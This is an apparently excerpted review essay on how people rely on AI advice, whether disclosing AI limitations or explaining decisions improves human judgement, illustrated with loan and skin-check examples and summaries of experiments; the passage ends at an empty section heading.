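A low RAIR indicates under-reliance, and a low RSR indicates over-reliance. Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never does has the reverse. An explanation can raise one ratio while lowering the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw only feature-based explanations, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation.

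Other researchers have since used these ratios, for instance to study medical diagnosis in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), but the ratios are not a settled standard. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes three main approaches to measuring appropriate reliance and finds little research on whether they are valid across different fields.

### A warning that makes decisions worse

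Suppose a bank tests a loan officer on old loans whose outcomes it knows. She disagrees with an AI model about 40 of them. The model is right about 30 and she is right about 10. The bank then warns her that the model makes mistakes and repeats the test with 40 similar disagreements.

| | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the model is right | 24 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Holds firm when she is right | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
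| RAIR | 80% | 60% |
| RSR | 30% | 60% |
| Correct final decisions | 27 of 40 | 24 of 40 |

The warning reduces over-reliance, because she now follows wrong advice four times instead of seven. But she also rejects right advice 12 times instead of six, so she makes three more mistakes overall. Alongside the two ratios, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports people's accuracy in cases where their first answer differed from the advice. Her accuracy in those cases would fall from 67.5% to 60%.

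The loan officer's decisions get worse even though she becomes better at telling good advice from bad. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) measures appropriate reliance by dividing the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. The result is 1 for someone who can't tell the difference. For the loan officer it rises from 1.14 (80% divided by 70%) to 1.5 (60% divided by 40%), so by this measure the warning has made her reliance more appropriate. However, the model is right in three-quarters of their disagreements, so most of the advice she now doubts is good. If she had followed the model every time, she would have made 30 correct decisions.

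The same warning would have helped with a worse model. If the model had been right in 20 of the 40 disagreements and she had changed or kept her decisions at the same rates, she would have made 22 correct decisions without the warning and 24 with it. At these rates, the warning improves her decisions whenever the model is right in fewer than 60% of disagreements. It could also be worthwhile with the better model if the mistakes it prevents are, on average, more than twice as harmful as those it causes.

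Experimental results therefore depend heavily on the share of good advice, which researchers often set artificially. Schemmer and colleagues' system for detecting fake hotel reviews was 86% accurate, but they selected reviews so that the system was right about only half. Bo and colleagues also gave people good and bad advice equally often. A warning that improves decisions under these conditions could make them worse in ordinary use, where the system is usually right.

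### Good reliance without understanding

People can rely on a system well without understanding it. Fok and Weld describe an AI system that reports whether a maze can be solved and highlights a path as its explanation. A person can trace the path, accept the answer if the path is unbroken, and solve the maze herself if it isn't. She could have a high RAIR and a high RSR without knowing how the system finds paths or which mazes it will get wrong. She understands why the answer is right, but she would understand that just as well if another person had drawn the path.

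Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people check the system's recommendation in this way. Few explanations of lending decisions do, because nobody can check in advance whether a borrower will repay over the next four years. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disputes their claim, arguing that an explanation can also be useful through its correlations with the system's predictions and the facts of a case. For example, a loan officer might learn that the model is often wrong when it gives the lack of a current account as its main reason. She still couldn't check any single prediction, but she could rely on the model more appropriately because she would know when it was likely to be wrong, even if she had no idea why.

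Reliance scores can also improve because people follow the advice more often, whether or not it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, with no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

Poor reliance does not prove a lack of understanding either. If the bank forbade the officer to overrule the model, she would have a low RSR even though she has noticed its mistakes about seasonal workers.

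None of these reliance measures applies to loan applicants, because they can't choose whether to follow the model's output. Testing how well loan officers rely on a model doesn't show whether rejected applicants understand why they were rejected. To measure that, researchers would have to ask applicants what would have changed the decision, how likely it is to be wrong, and what the rejection letter leaves out.

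## Whether telling users about limitations improves their judgement

After a developer truthfully discloses a limitation, users still have to take it in, draw the right conclusions and act on them. Laws requiring lenders to state interest rates and food companies to list nutrients depended on the same steps long before AI. Their record gives a first indication of what to expect, and researchers have recently run several experiments with AI systems.

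### The case against mandated disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) examined laws that require one party to give another standard information before a decision, such as a lender's terms or the risks of an operation. They found several hundred such laws in California, Michigan and Illinois alone. Lawmakers assume that more information leads to better decisions, but after surveying research on the effects of disclosure, Ben-Shahar and Schneider concluded that the laws regularly fail. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

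Their evidence suggests that people drop out at every step of the disclosure process. Few people look at the information to begin with. In one survey, less than 1% of patients knew the rating of their hospital or surgeon, even though laws required quality report cards.

Users who read a disclosure may not understand it. Researchers asked women of above-average literacy how often a coin would come up heads in 1,000 flips, what 1% of 1,000 is, and what percentage 1 in 1,000 is. Only 16% answered all three correctly, and 30% answered none correctly. Many of them would struggle to understand an AI system's error rate.

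People can also understand every word and still draw the wrong conclusion because they lack background knowledge. Some people choosing a health plan thought that a high rate of hospital admissions for pneumonia meant the plan readily approved hospital treatment, when it actually meant the plan had failed to vaccinate its members. Finally, people forget what they are told. Studies of informed consent repeatedly find that patients remember about a third of the basic information when they answer open questions, and about half when they answer multiple-choice ones.

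Ben-Shahar and Schneider think that plainer language, the usual remedy, can achieve little. Technical words express complex ideas briefly, so a text without them has to be longer, and people are less likely to read it. One carefully simplified guide for prostate-cancer patients still required the reading skills of a 12- or 13-year-old, which they estimate roughly half the population lacks.

They criticize the standard package of information that a lawmaker designs in advance for everyone, and do not deny that information can help people. A model card's limitations section is such a package, but a warning shown only beside doubtful answers would not be. They also judge disclosure mainly by whether it helps recipients make better decisions, so their evidence is less relevant to disclosure to regulators or journalists.

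### Restaurant grades and chemical safety sheets

The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that Ben-Shahar and Schneider ignore many situations where mandatory disclosure seems to work. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) argue in *Full Disclosure* that it works in some places and not in others because people have limited time and attention, so they use new information only if it fits easily into a decision they are already making.

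Their favourite example is restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles County, where restaurant entrances have displayed a letter grade from the latest inspection since 1997. Diners see the grade while choosing where to eat, and they know from school what an A or a C means. Later research, reviewed in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), found that prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and drew customers towards the cleaner ones.

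Safety sheets for dangerous chemicals have done much less. American employers have had to provide them since 1983, but one study found that workers could understand only about 60% of the information. Even when workers understood it, many had little use for it because they found it daunting to change jobs or to persuade a manager to use a different chemical.

Fung and colleagues conclude that to use disclosed information, people must see it as valuable for their own goals, get it in a convenient form when they are deciding, and be able to understand it. Even then, their decisions may not improve. A shopper who reads a nutrition label might switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, or choose healthier biscuits and eat more of them. The label would then have changed her behaviour without improving her health. Similarly, a warning can make people trust an AI system less without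 improving their decisions.

Both sides agree that disclosure often fails. Fung and colleagues analysed 18 policies and found that disclosure is frequently ineffective or counterproductive, but they think better design can often prevent this, while Ben-Shahar and Schneider think failure is inherent in the method.

The man with a mole on dark skin is well placed to use a disclosure, by the standards of *Full Disclosure*. He is already deciding whether to see a doctor, so he could act at once if the app displayed next to his result that it misses half of the cancers on skin like his. He would probably never see the same sentence in a model card. The loan applicant is more like the factory worker, because even if she learned that half of the bank's refusals are mistaken, she couldn't choose which model the bank uses.

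### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

A short notice below a chatbot's answers is easy to understand and visible when people need it, but it applies equally to every answer, so it can't help them tell which answers are wrong.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested such a warning with 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis, and could change their answer. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students who saw the warning changed 15.9% of their diagnoses, and those who did not changed 15.3%.

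This is weaker evidence against warnings than the title suggests. On a scale from 0 (ignoring advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), the students gave the advice a weight of 0.15, compared with an average of 0.30 in earlier studies of advice-taking. They therefore relied on ChatGPT too little for a warning to make much difference. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that the warning halved the odds of changing a diagnosis, or that it more than doubled them. Because Kıyak and colleagues wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, the trial can't show whether the warning led to better or worse decisions.

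Bo and colleagues could measure people's judgement because they used questions with right answers. They gave 400 people two logic questions from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and answered again. One group received plain advice. A second group received the same advice followed by a standing disclaimer that began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third group saw highlights on the words the model had been least certain of when it produced them. A fourth group received advice that argued for an answer without stating it.

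On the logic questions, people who at first disagreed with the advice behaved as follows. The last column is the ratio between the two rates, which is 1 for people who can't tell right advice from wrong.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Standing disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
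| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

All three changes reduced over-reliance, but only the disclaimer produced a statistically significant improvement in the ratio. Across all the groups, participants' confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they made the right choice, but in the disclaimer group, people who followed the advice gained less confidence when it was wrong than when it was right.

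The simplest change, the disclaimer, surprisingly did best, but this may be due to luck. It significantly improved the ratio only for the logic questions, with a p-value of 0.04. No change significantly improved the ratio for the jars, which Bo and colleagues calculated in three ways. With the logic questions, they made 12 comparisons between a changed version and plain advice, and about one comparison in 20 would look significant by chance even if none of the changes had any effect. The disclaimer also did not significantly raise the share of correct final answers. Each participant saw it only a few times, and Bo and colleagues expect that people may learn to ignore a notice that never changes.

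Like the loan officer's warning, the other changes cost more when the advice is usually right. If a model were right in 90 of 100 disagreements with its users, then at the rates in the table highlighting would stop people from following about two pieces of wrong advice, but they would also reject about 13 more pieces of right advice. (The fall from 66% to 52% was not statistically significant, so the true cost could be smaller.)

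*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people deal with false answers from AI systems. Of the methods it covers, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. The review notes that people can doubt an answer without checking it, and can check it without finding the mistake. Nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on an answer, and few measured whether they doubted it, so when a warning fails, it is hard to tell whether people missed it or noticed it and carried on.

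One study in the review separates these possibilities. Spearing and colleagues (2025) warned people about AI as a source of information before showing them AI-written misinformation. The warning lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of the false claims they read. They believed the warning but did not apply it to the text in front of them.

Organisations have reasons to post general warnings anyway, since warnings cost almost nothing and a company may hope that they limit its liability. Blanchard and colleagues think this protection is weak. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Companies may also undermine their own warnings by advertising the same system as reliable.

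### A weakness demonstrated in advance

A developer could instead show people a particular weakness before they use a system. Ventura and colleagues tried this with 418 British adults in October 2025. Each participant judged 15 predictions by a system that classifies skin marks. For each one, they saw the image, a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a map of the areas that influenced the prediction, and a reliability score, which showed how closely the image resembled the system's training images.

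Before they began, participants received one of five introductions:

- no examples of predictions;
- two examples in which the system was confident;
- two examples in which it was unsure;
- one example of each;
- one example of each, with a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction, although the skin mark was the same.

Answers to two check questions indicated that people had taken in the demonstration. But it had no reliable effect on their overall trust in the system, which Ventura and colleagues measured with a questionnaire at the end. It had some effect on judgements of individual predictions, but mostly only in comparison with the introduction that had no examples. Ventura and colleagues compared these judgements with six measures of the system's performance. The demonstration significantly affected how well people's trust matched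 three of the measures and how well their estimates of accuracy matched four. Whether the examples showed confident or unsure predictions made no consistent difference.

Which cases people saw appeared to matter much more than the introduction. The system did better on some of the five sets of 15 cases than on others. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how closely people's trust matched performance, and the introduction explained another 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with a system influences people more than what they learn beforehand.

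That comparison probably exaggerates the role of experience. Someone who gave every prediction a trust rating of 70% without looking at it would be about three points too low if the system got 11 of her 15 cases right (73%), but about 17 points too high if it got only eight right (53%). The set of cases would strongly affect how well her trust matched the system's performance, even though she had learned nothing from them. The trust ratings themselves are a fairer test, and on that measure the two effects were nearly equal. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in ratings, and the introduction explained a further 5.4%.

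The experiment also gave the demonstration little chance to help. The 15 cases were ordinary test images, so knowing that the system performs poorly on blurred or rotated pictures did not tell participants which of its predictions were wrong. That knowledge would be more useful to someone about to photograph a mole with a phone, who could take a sharper picture. Ventura and colleagues measured trust, not decisions, so participants did not have to choose between accepting a result and going to a doctor.

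Participants did not become better judges of the system over the 15 cases, which may be because they never learned whether its predictions were correct.

### Accuracy figures at the moment of choice

Many experiments have found that people rely more on a system if researchers describe it as more accurate. Erlei and colleagues tested whether this information also helps people choose between systems. In each round of their experiment, participants could make a decision themselves, such as whether a hotel review was fake, or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. Each system had an accuracy score and a data quality score, which indicated how well it would perform on new cases. Some participants saw no scores, others saw only the accuracy score, and one group, which faced a large share of poor systems, saw both.

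Participants who saw no scores delegated too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common. Seeing the accuracy score alone helped people avoid poor systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of those systems. But people found the score harder to use well as poor systems became more common. The score changed which systems people delegated to, but not how often they delegated.

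The group that saw both scores avoided the poor systems but used the good ones too little. These participants delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that they could see were right 90% of the time, and ended up about 20% worse off on average than if they had always delegated. Erlei and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may be one cause.

An accuracy score in this experiment worked much like a restaurant grade, since people could compare all the options just before they chose one. But Erlei and colleagues set the scores themselves, so the scores were true. A real developer's figure may be too high or hide poor performance for some groups of people. A score is also of little use to someone who has only one system available, such as a loan officer, who usually can't choose between systems.

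### What people learn by using a system

Ventura and colleagues note that, in earlier experiments, the accuracy people observed often influenced them more than the accuracy they had read about. If people could learn a system's limitations by using it, disclosure would matter less. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested whether people learn this way.

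Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of these questions with an adviser, usually a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one for the wrong answer. The fifth conversation tested how much this record affected participants' willingness to follow the assistant. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

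| | Followed the helpful assistant | Followed the unhelpful assistant |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

People quickly learned which kind of assistant they had when they received feedback, but without feedback the unhelpful assistant was at least as persuasive as the helpful one. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive without feedback, so this is not evidence that people prefer bad advice. People tended to rely heavily on the assistant from the start, rather than gradually coming to trust a good one, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In the fourth experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

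Jones and colleagues chose questions that people find difficult. In a pilot test with 90 students, the average score was 47%, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Participants could therefore seldom recognise a wrong answer by themselves. People might do better on subjects they know, and in some earlier studies people did adjust to bad human advisers without feedback, for instance when an adviser's guesses were much worse than their own. But people often turn to an AI system because they don't know the answer.

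An assistant that is always wrong is also unusually easy to recognize as unreliable. If an assistant is wrong about one question in 20, someone who asks it five questions has a 77% chance of seeing no mistakes. She would need far more feedback than Jones and colleagues' participants received to learn how often it fails, and even more to learn which questions it fails on.

Many users get little feedback. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults, and she never finds out whether the applicants she refused would have repaid. Doctors learn whether the moles they remove were cancerous, but they may not hear about a cancer the system missed until much later, if at all. In such cases people have to depend on what the developer or deployer discloses. Participants in the four experiments weren't told about an assistant's limitations, so the results can't show whether a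 good disclosure would have made up for the missing feedback.

### When an admission raises trust or compliance

Some research suggests that admitting a fault can make advice more influential. Most of it concerns human advisers with conflicts of interest, such as those who earn more if a client chooses a particular product. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found in six experiments that when advisers disclosed such a conflict, people trusted the advice less but could feel more pressure to follow it. After the disclosure, turning down the advice means refusing to help the adviser, and some people feel obliged to comply. The pressure was weaker when someone else disclosed the conflict.

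This effect probably does not apply to someone using a chatbot alone, since the chatbot has no obvious personal interest for the user to satisfy. It could arise when a person recommends the system. For example, a doctor might offer a patient an AI skin check and mention that the clinic earns a fee for each one. The patient may then doubt the advice but find it awkward to refuse.

Disclosure can also raise trust directly. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers could take a blogger's disclosure of a conflict of interest as a sign of expertise, which made the blogger more persuasive. The effect weakened when readers thought carefully about what the disclosure meant. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, treats this increase in trust and the pressure to comply as separate processes, so a disclosure might lower trust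 in one setting and raise it in another.

There is very little evidence that AI systems gain trust by disclosing their limitations. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) reports that some of 52 survey participants read AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty, but found that a disclaimer's placement had no significant effect. A conflict of interest also differs from a limitation because it gives people a reason to suspect an adviser's motives, while a limitation concerns only how well a system performs.

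The experiments on human advisers also suggest judging a disclosure by what people do, not only by what they say. Customers could report in a survey that they trust a company's advice less, even as they follow it more often.

### Which disclosures the evidence favours

The evidence favours specific disclosures over general ones. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), who gave people descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. In three domains, these descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately.

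Specific information about a tool's limitations lets people decide which results to check. Suppose a clinic has used the mole-checking tool on 10,000 images, the tool has made 500 mistakes, and the clinic can have a doctor review only 1,000 of the images. If the clinic knows only that the tool can make mistakes, it has no reason to pick some images over others, and a random 1,000 would contain about 50 of the mistakes. If it knows that accuracy is much lower on dark skin, it can review the 1,000 images of dark skin, which contain 230 mistakes, more than four times as many.

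However, Cabrera and colleagues compared their descriptions with no descriptions, not with a general warning. Blanchard and colleagues also found no study that varied the subject of the answers to see whether people check risky subjects more carefully. The case for specific disclosure therefore rests partly on comparing experiments that differed in many other ways. Specific descriptions also help only if users can recognise the cases they cover. A loan officer could easily apply a warning about seasonal workers, but not one about applicants whose records are unlike those the model learned from.

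It is less clear when people should receive the information. Fung and colleagues' cases suggest that it should appear at the moment of decision, and the accuracy scores that helped Erlei and colleagues' participants appeared then. Ventura and colleagues' demonstration came beforehand and had little effect. But these disclosures differed in content as well as timing. The warning that Kıyak and colleagues tested made no difference, even though students saw it together with the advice. None of these experiments tested the same information about a limitation at different times. Showing information at the moment of decision probably helps only when it bears on that particular decision.

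The evidence for feedback is stronger, because Jones and colleagues varied only the feedback in their third experiment. Deployers could provide some feedback even where it is rare in daily work. A bank could have its loan officers practise on old loans whose outcomes it knows, and show them after each one whether the model had been right. A clinic could do the same with images that have a confirmed diagnosis. The practice cases would have to include enough of the model's mistakes for people to notice a pattern, but the trainer would also have to tell people how rare such mistakes are in ordinary use, or they might learn to reject good advice. The bank's old loans would leave out the applicants it refused, so officers would get no practice at spotting mistaken refusals.

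All these experiments study people who receive advice from a system and can decide whether to follow it. They provide almost no evidence about people who are subject to a system's decisions. A rejected loan applicant, for example, sees one decision, gets no practice at judging the system, and will not find out whether the rejection was a mistake.

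## Whether explaining a decision makes people understand it

Besides disclosing the model's limitations, the bank can explain why it rejected the applicant. If the argument for transparency is right, the explanation should help her challenge the decision or reapply successfully, and similar explanations should help the loan officer notice which of the model's scores are wrong.

### Three explanations of one refusal

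Suppose the bank can send the applicant one of three explanations of her 70% risk score. To keep the arithmetic short, the model uses only the length of the loan and her bank balance. All the figures are invented.

The first explanation is a feature-importance chart. It starts from the average applicant's risk of 30%, then adds 25 points for the length of her loan and 15 for her low balance to reach 70%. SHAP, a common method, calculates these contributions by adding the facts about her one at a time and averaging the model's predictions over other applicants' values for any fact not yet added. The prediction is 30% with neither fact, 52% with only the length, 42% with only the balance, and 70% with both. The length therefore adds 22 points if it comes first and 28 if it comes second, which averages 25. The balance adds 12 or 18, which averages 15.

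The second is a counterfactual explanation: if she had asked for a 24-month loan instead of a 48-month one, her risk would have been 24%, just under the bank's threshold of 25%. A program can find such an explanation by trying altered versions of her application, starting with the most similar, until the decision changes. Which version is most similar depends on how the programmers weigh a month of borrowing against a euro in the bank. A different weighting might have produced the advice to keep the 48 months and add €3,000 to her account.

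The third is a curve. The bank reruns her application with every loan length from 6 to 60 months, changing nothing else, and plots the results. Suppose the curve crosses 25% just after 24 months, climbs to 70% at 42 months and stays flat after that. She can see that a loan of 42 months would have made no difference. The feature-importance chart doesn't show this, because the 25 points it gives to the length of her loan are measured relative to other applicants and don't predict what a slightly shorter loan would do.

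| Her question | Feature importance | Counterfactual | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which fact counted most? | Yes | No | No |
| Did the loan's length count against her? | Yes | No | No |
| What would a slightly shorter loan do? | No | No | Yes |
| What change would get her approved? | No | Yes | Yes, if the curve crosses the threshold |
| Does the same hold for other applicants? | No | No | No |
| How often is the model wrong? | No | No | No |

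Even if a shorter loan would have got her approved, the length she asked for may not have counted against her. If most applicants also asked for 48 months, the length would add almost nothing to her score compared with theirs, though shortening the loan would still help. The curves for length and balance don't show which fact mattered more, because both pass through 70% at her actual values.

### Answers that the explanation does not contain

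The first five rows of the table draw on *Explanation Navigator*, in which Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi studied what people do when an explanation can't answer their question. They interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. Each participant examined the three kinds of explanation for "Alex", whose score of 31 out of 100 was too low for a higher credit limit. For each explanation, they answered four questions like the first four in the table and described their reasoning.

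They generally read the explanations correctly when the answer was there, but they rarely noticed when it was missing, and instead invented a rule for how the explanation worked. All nine judged the importance of a fact from the steepness or shape of its curve. Seven assumed that the facts in the counterfactual explanation were the ones that had counted most. Four used the feature-importance chart to decide whether Alex should raise or lower a value, and one of them reasoned that since three facts had counted against him, "their values were low and we need to increase them".

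Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi then showed participants all three explanations side by side, which together answered every question, but this did not reliably correct their mistakes. People often kept using the explanation they found most intuitive and took the others as confirmation. One person had wrongly inferred feature importance from the curves, saw that the feature-importance chart seemed to match, and concluded that the curves did show importance. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did little better, because it never pointed out what was wrong with the earlier inference.

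The researchers therefore built a chatbot that did so, and tested it online with 316 people. About half saw feature-importance charts and half saw curves. Within each half, one group had only the explanation and a brief note about what it showed. A second group could also question a chatbot, which told them when the explanation couldn't support an answer, and why. A third group's chatbot did the same, but also supplied another explanation that could support an answer. The chatbot groups practised on two applicants and had to ask at least five questions about each. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. For six of the ten, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

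| Share of correct answers | Explanation and note | Chatbot states limits | Chatbot also supplies another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, all questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Feature importance, "cannot tell" questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curve, all questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| Curve, "cannot tell" questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The overall scores need some care. Someone who answered "cannot tell" every time would have got 60%, more than either group without a chatbot. A higher total could therefore mean only that people had become more sceptical. But scores on the answerable questions about feature importance also rose, from 67.6% to 79.2% with the first chatbot and 80.4% with the second, so people had become better at telling the two kinds of question apart. (Two of the published totals for feature importance don't quite match their parts,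 which would give about 44% instead of 49.3% and 72% instead of 76.0%. The order of the groups is the same either way.)

The comparison with the groups that had no chatbot is not entirely fair, because the chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study and were told to look for what the explanation could and couldn't show. The two chatbots are easier to compare, because both groups took about 16 minutes. Supplying another explanation raised scores on the "cannot tell" questions by 16 points for feature importance and 26 for the curve. A likely reason is that someone who learns only that she can't answer her question from a chart still wants an answer and may go back to guessing. Seeing a chart that does contain the answer also makes the difference between the two charts clearer.

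No group in the experiment received extra explanations without a statement of limits. The finding that more explanations don't correct people's mistakes therefore depends on the nine interviews.

The results suggest that an explanation needs to come with a statement of its specific limits, and that a general note is not enough. The groups without a chatbot had a note about what their explanation showed, and still recognised few of the questions it couldn't answer. The chatbots responded to the particular mistake a person was about to make. A bank could try to do the same in a letter by stating beside the feature-importance chart that it doesn't show whether a slightly shorter loan would help, and adding the curve that does. The study didn't test a fixed text like this. Anticipating the right questions might be hard, since 77.5% of the questions people put to the chatbots went beyond what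 their explanation could show.

The groups' scores differed widely, but their ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand did not differ significantly. Asking people whether they understood would therefore have missed the differences in scores.

The study also did not test whether participants would have chosen a better loan or made a better appeal, since they had not been refused anything and made no decisions. They took the test straight after practising, and may have forgotten the lesson a month later. A bank that used such a chatbot would also have to watch for mistakes, since the one in the study chose the right explanation for 83 of 100 sampled questions.

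### A visible model and its mistakes

A loan officer has to understand a model's explanation correctly and also notice when the model is wrong. An older series of experiments tested whether people notice a model's mistakes better when they can see how it works, and found that in some conditions they did worse.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The first experiment had 1,250 participants. The model appeared to use either two or eight facts about each apartment, and its workings were either hidden or shown as a list of amounts to add for each bathroom and square foot. For the apartments the researchers compared, all four versions gave the same predictions. Participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave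 their own estimate.

The last apartment was unusual, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high.

| Version of the model | Average error in guessing its predictions | Average estimate for the unusual apartment |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts, visible | $132,000 | $1.48 million |
| Eight facts, visible | $261,000 | $1.38 million |
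| Two facts, hidden | $206,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight facts, hidden | $239,000 | $1.25 million |

People who saw the simple model with its workings visible were the best at predicting its output, so in one sense they understood it best. Showing the workings of the eight-fact model didn't help people predict its output. On ordinary apartments, where people would have done better to follow the model, those who saw the simple, visible model followed it no more closely than those who saw the eight-fact model with its workings hidden. On the unusual apartment, people who could see the workings stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not, even though the cause of the error was visible to them.

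The second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave much the same results. In the third, about 1,000 people first estimated every price by themselves, and the visible model no longer made them worse at correcting the error. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible detail had distracted people from the odd layout, and that people who had correctly guessed the model's high price then kept their own estimates too close to it.

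The researchers tested the first part of this explanation on another 800 people, without the guessing step. Some participants saw a message pointing out that an apartment's combination of features was unusual. People who could see how the model worked were again worse at correcting its error, but not if they had seen the message. A bank could likewise mark applications that differ from most of those in its records, without needing to know whether the model was wrong about them.

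Static displays like these may also be a poor way to teach people how a model works. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Cheng and colleagues found that interactive explanations raised people's comprehension but not their trust. The lack of added trust is not necessarily a failure, because someone who understands a bad system should trust it less. But most explanations are still static, according to the research Zhang and colleagues review.

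### Reasons that persuade

Many early studies reported that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the systems in these studies were more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with the system more often would have raised their scores. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the system's help, but the system alone was right 87% of the time, so it would have been best to leave the people out.

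Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the system were about equally accurate. Across the studies, 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test. Some saw the system's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that supported the answer or, for the logic questions, a written argument.

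On all three tasks, people and the system together did better than either alone, but explanations brought no significant improvement over showing the system's confidence. They tended to raise accuracy when the system was right and lower it when the system was wrong, because people accepted its answer more often in both cases. In one example from the pilot study, a beer review opened with praise and ended with criticism. If the system called the review positive and highlighted only the praise, a reader could stop before reaching the criticism. Highlighting evidence for both answers somewhat reduced the tendency to accept wrong answers in the pilot, but a version that did so only when the system was unsure brought no significant gain in the main study.

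The highlighted praise was in the review, and the system had probably relied on it. An explanation can therefore be accurate and still mislead, because a system that reaches a wrong answer usually has some evidence for it. Half of the refused loan applicants would have repaid, but a loan officer who sees "48 months" and "low balance" beside a refusal will find the reasons plausible in their cases too.

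More recent studies also found that explanations can change people's behaviour without improving their judgement. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that written explanations affected how often people followed an AI system's predictions, but not how often people made the right decision. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments with 301 people in which Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased people's sense of understanding, and this increase largely accounted for a rise in trust, which would be misplaced if people understood less than they thought.

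### What the pooled studies show

Other experiments have found that explanations help, so the overall pattern matters more than any one result. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies, from 27 articles, that measured how often people made the right choice in tasks such as telling real reviews from fake ones.

People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who had the advice alone by only 0.09. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, advice with explanations would add about five points to the score of someone working alone, while explanations would add less than one point to the score of someone who already had the advice.

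Even the small figure may be too high. Haag rated each study for its risk of bias, for instance from poorly reported random assignment. Explanations added 0.05 standard deviations in low-risk studies, which could easily be due to chance, and 0.28 in high-risk studies. No kind of explanation did significantly better than the others. Feature importance added 0.11, while counterfactual explanations subtracted 0.02.

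These averages concern the last step of the argument, from understanding to better decisions. Haag left out studies that asked people to predict a model's output, which would have tested understanding more directly. A review of heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced a system, suggests that people can understand a system better without making better decisions. *How explainable AI affects human performance* covers 68 user studies and found that heat maps sometimes help but often make no difference or do harm. They helped less often with tasks about the image than with tasks about the AI system. A heat map over a photograph of a mole might therefore teach a doctor something about the skin tool without improving her diagnosis.

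Researchers also measure people's attitudes far more often than their behaviour. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 studies that measured trust and two that measured reliance. If explanations raise trust whether or not the system deserves it, hospital staff who read only the trust studies could conclude that the explanations work.

### When people can check the advice

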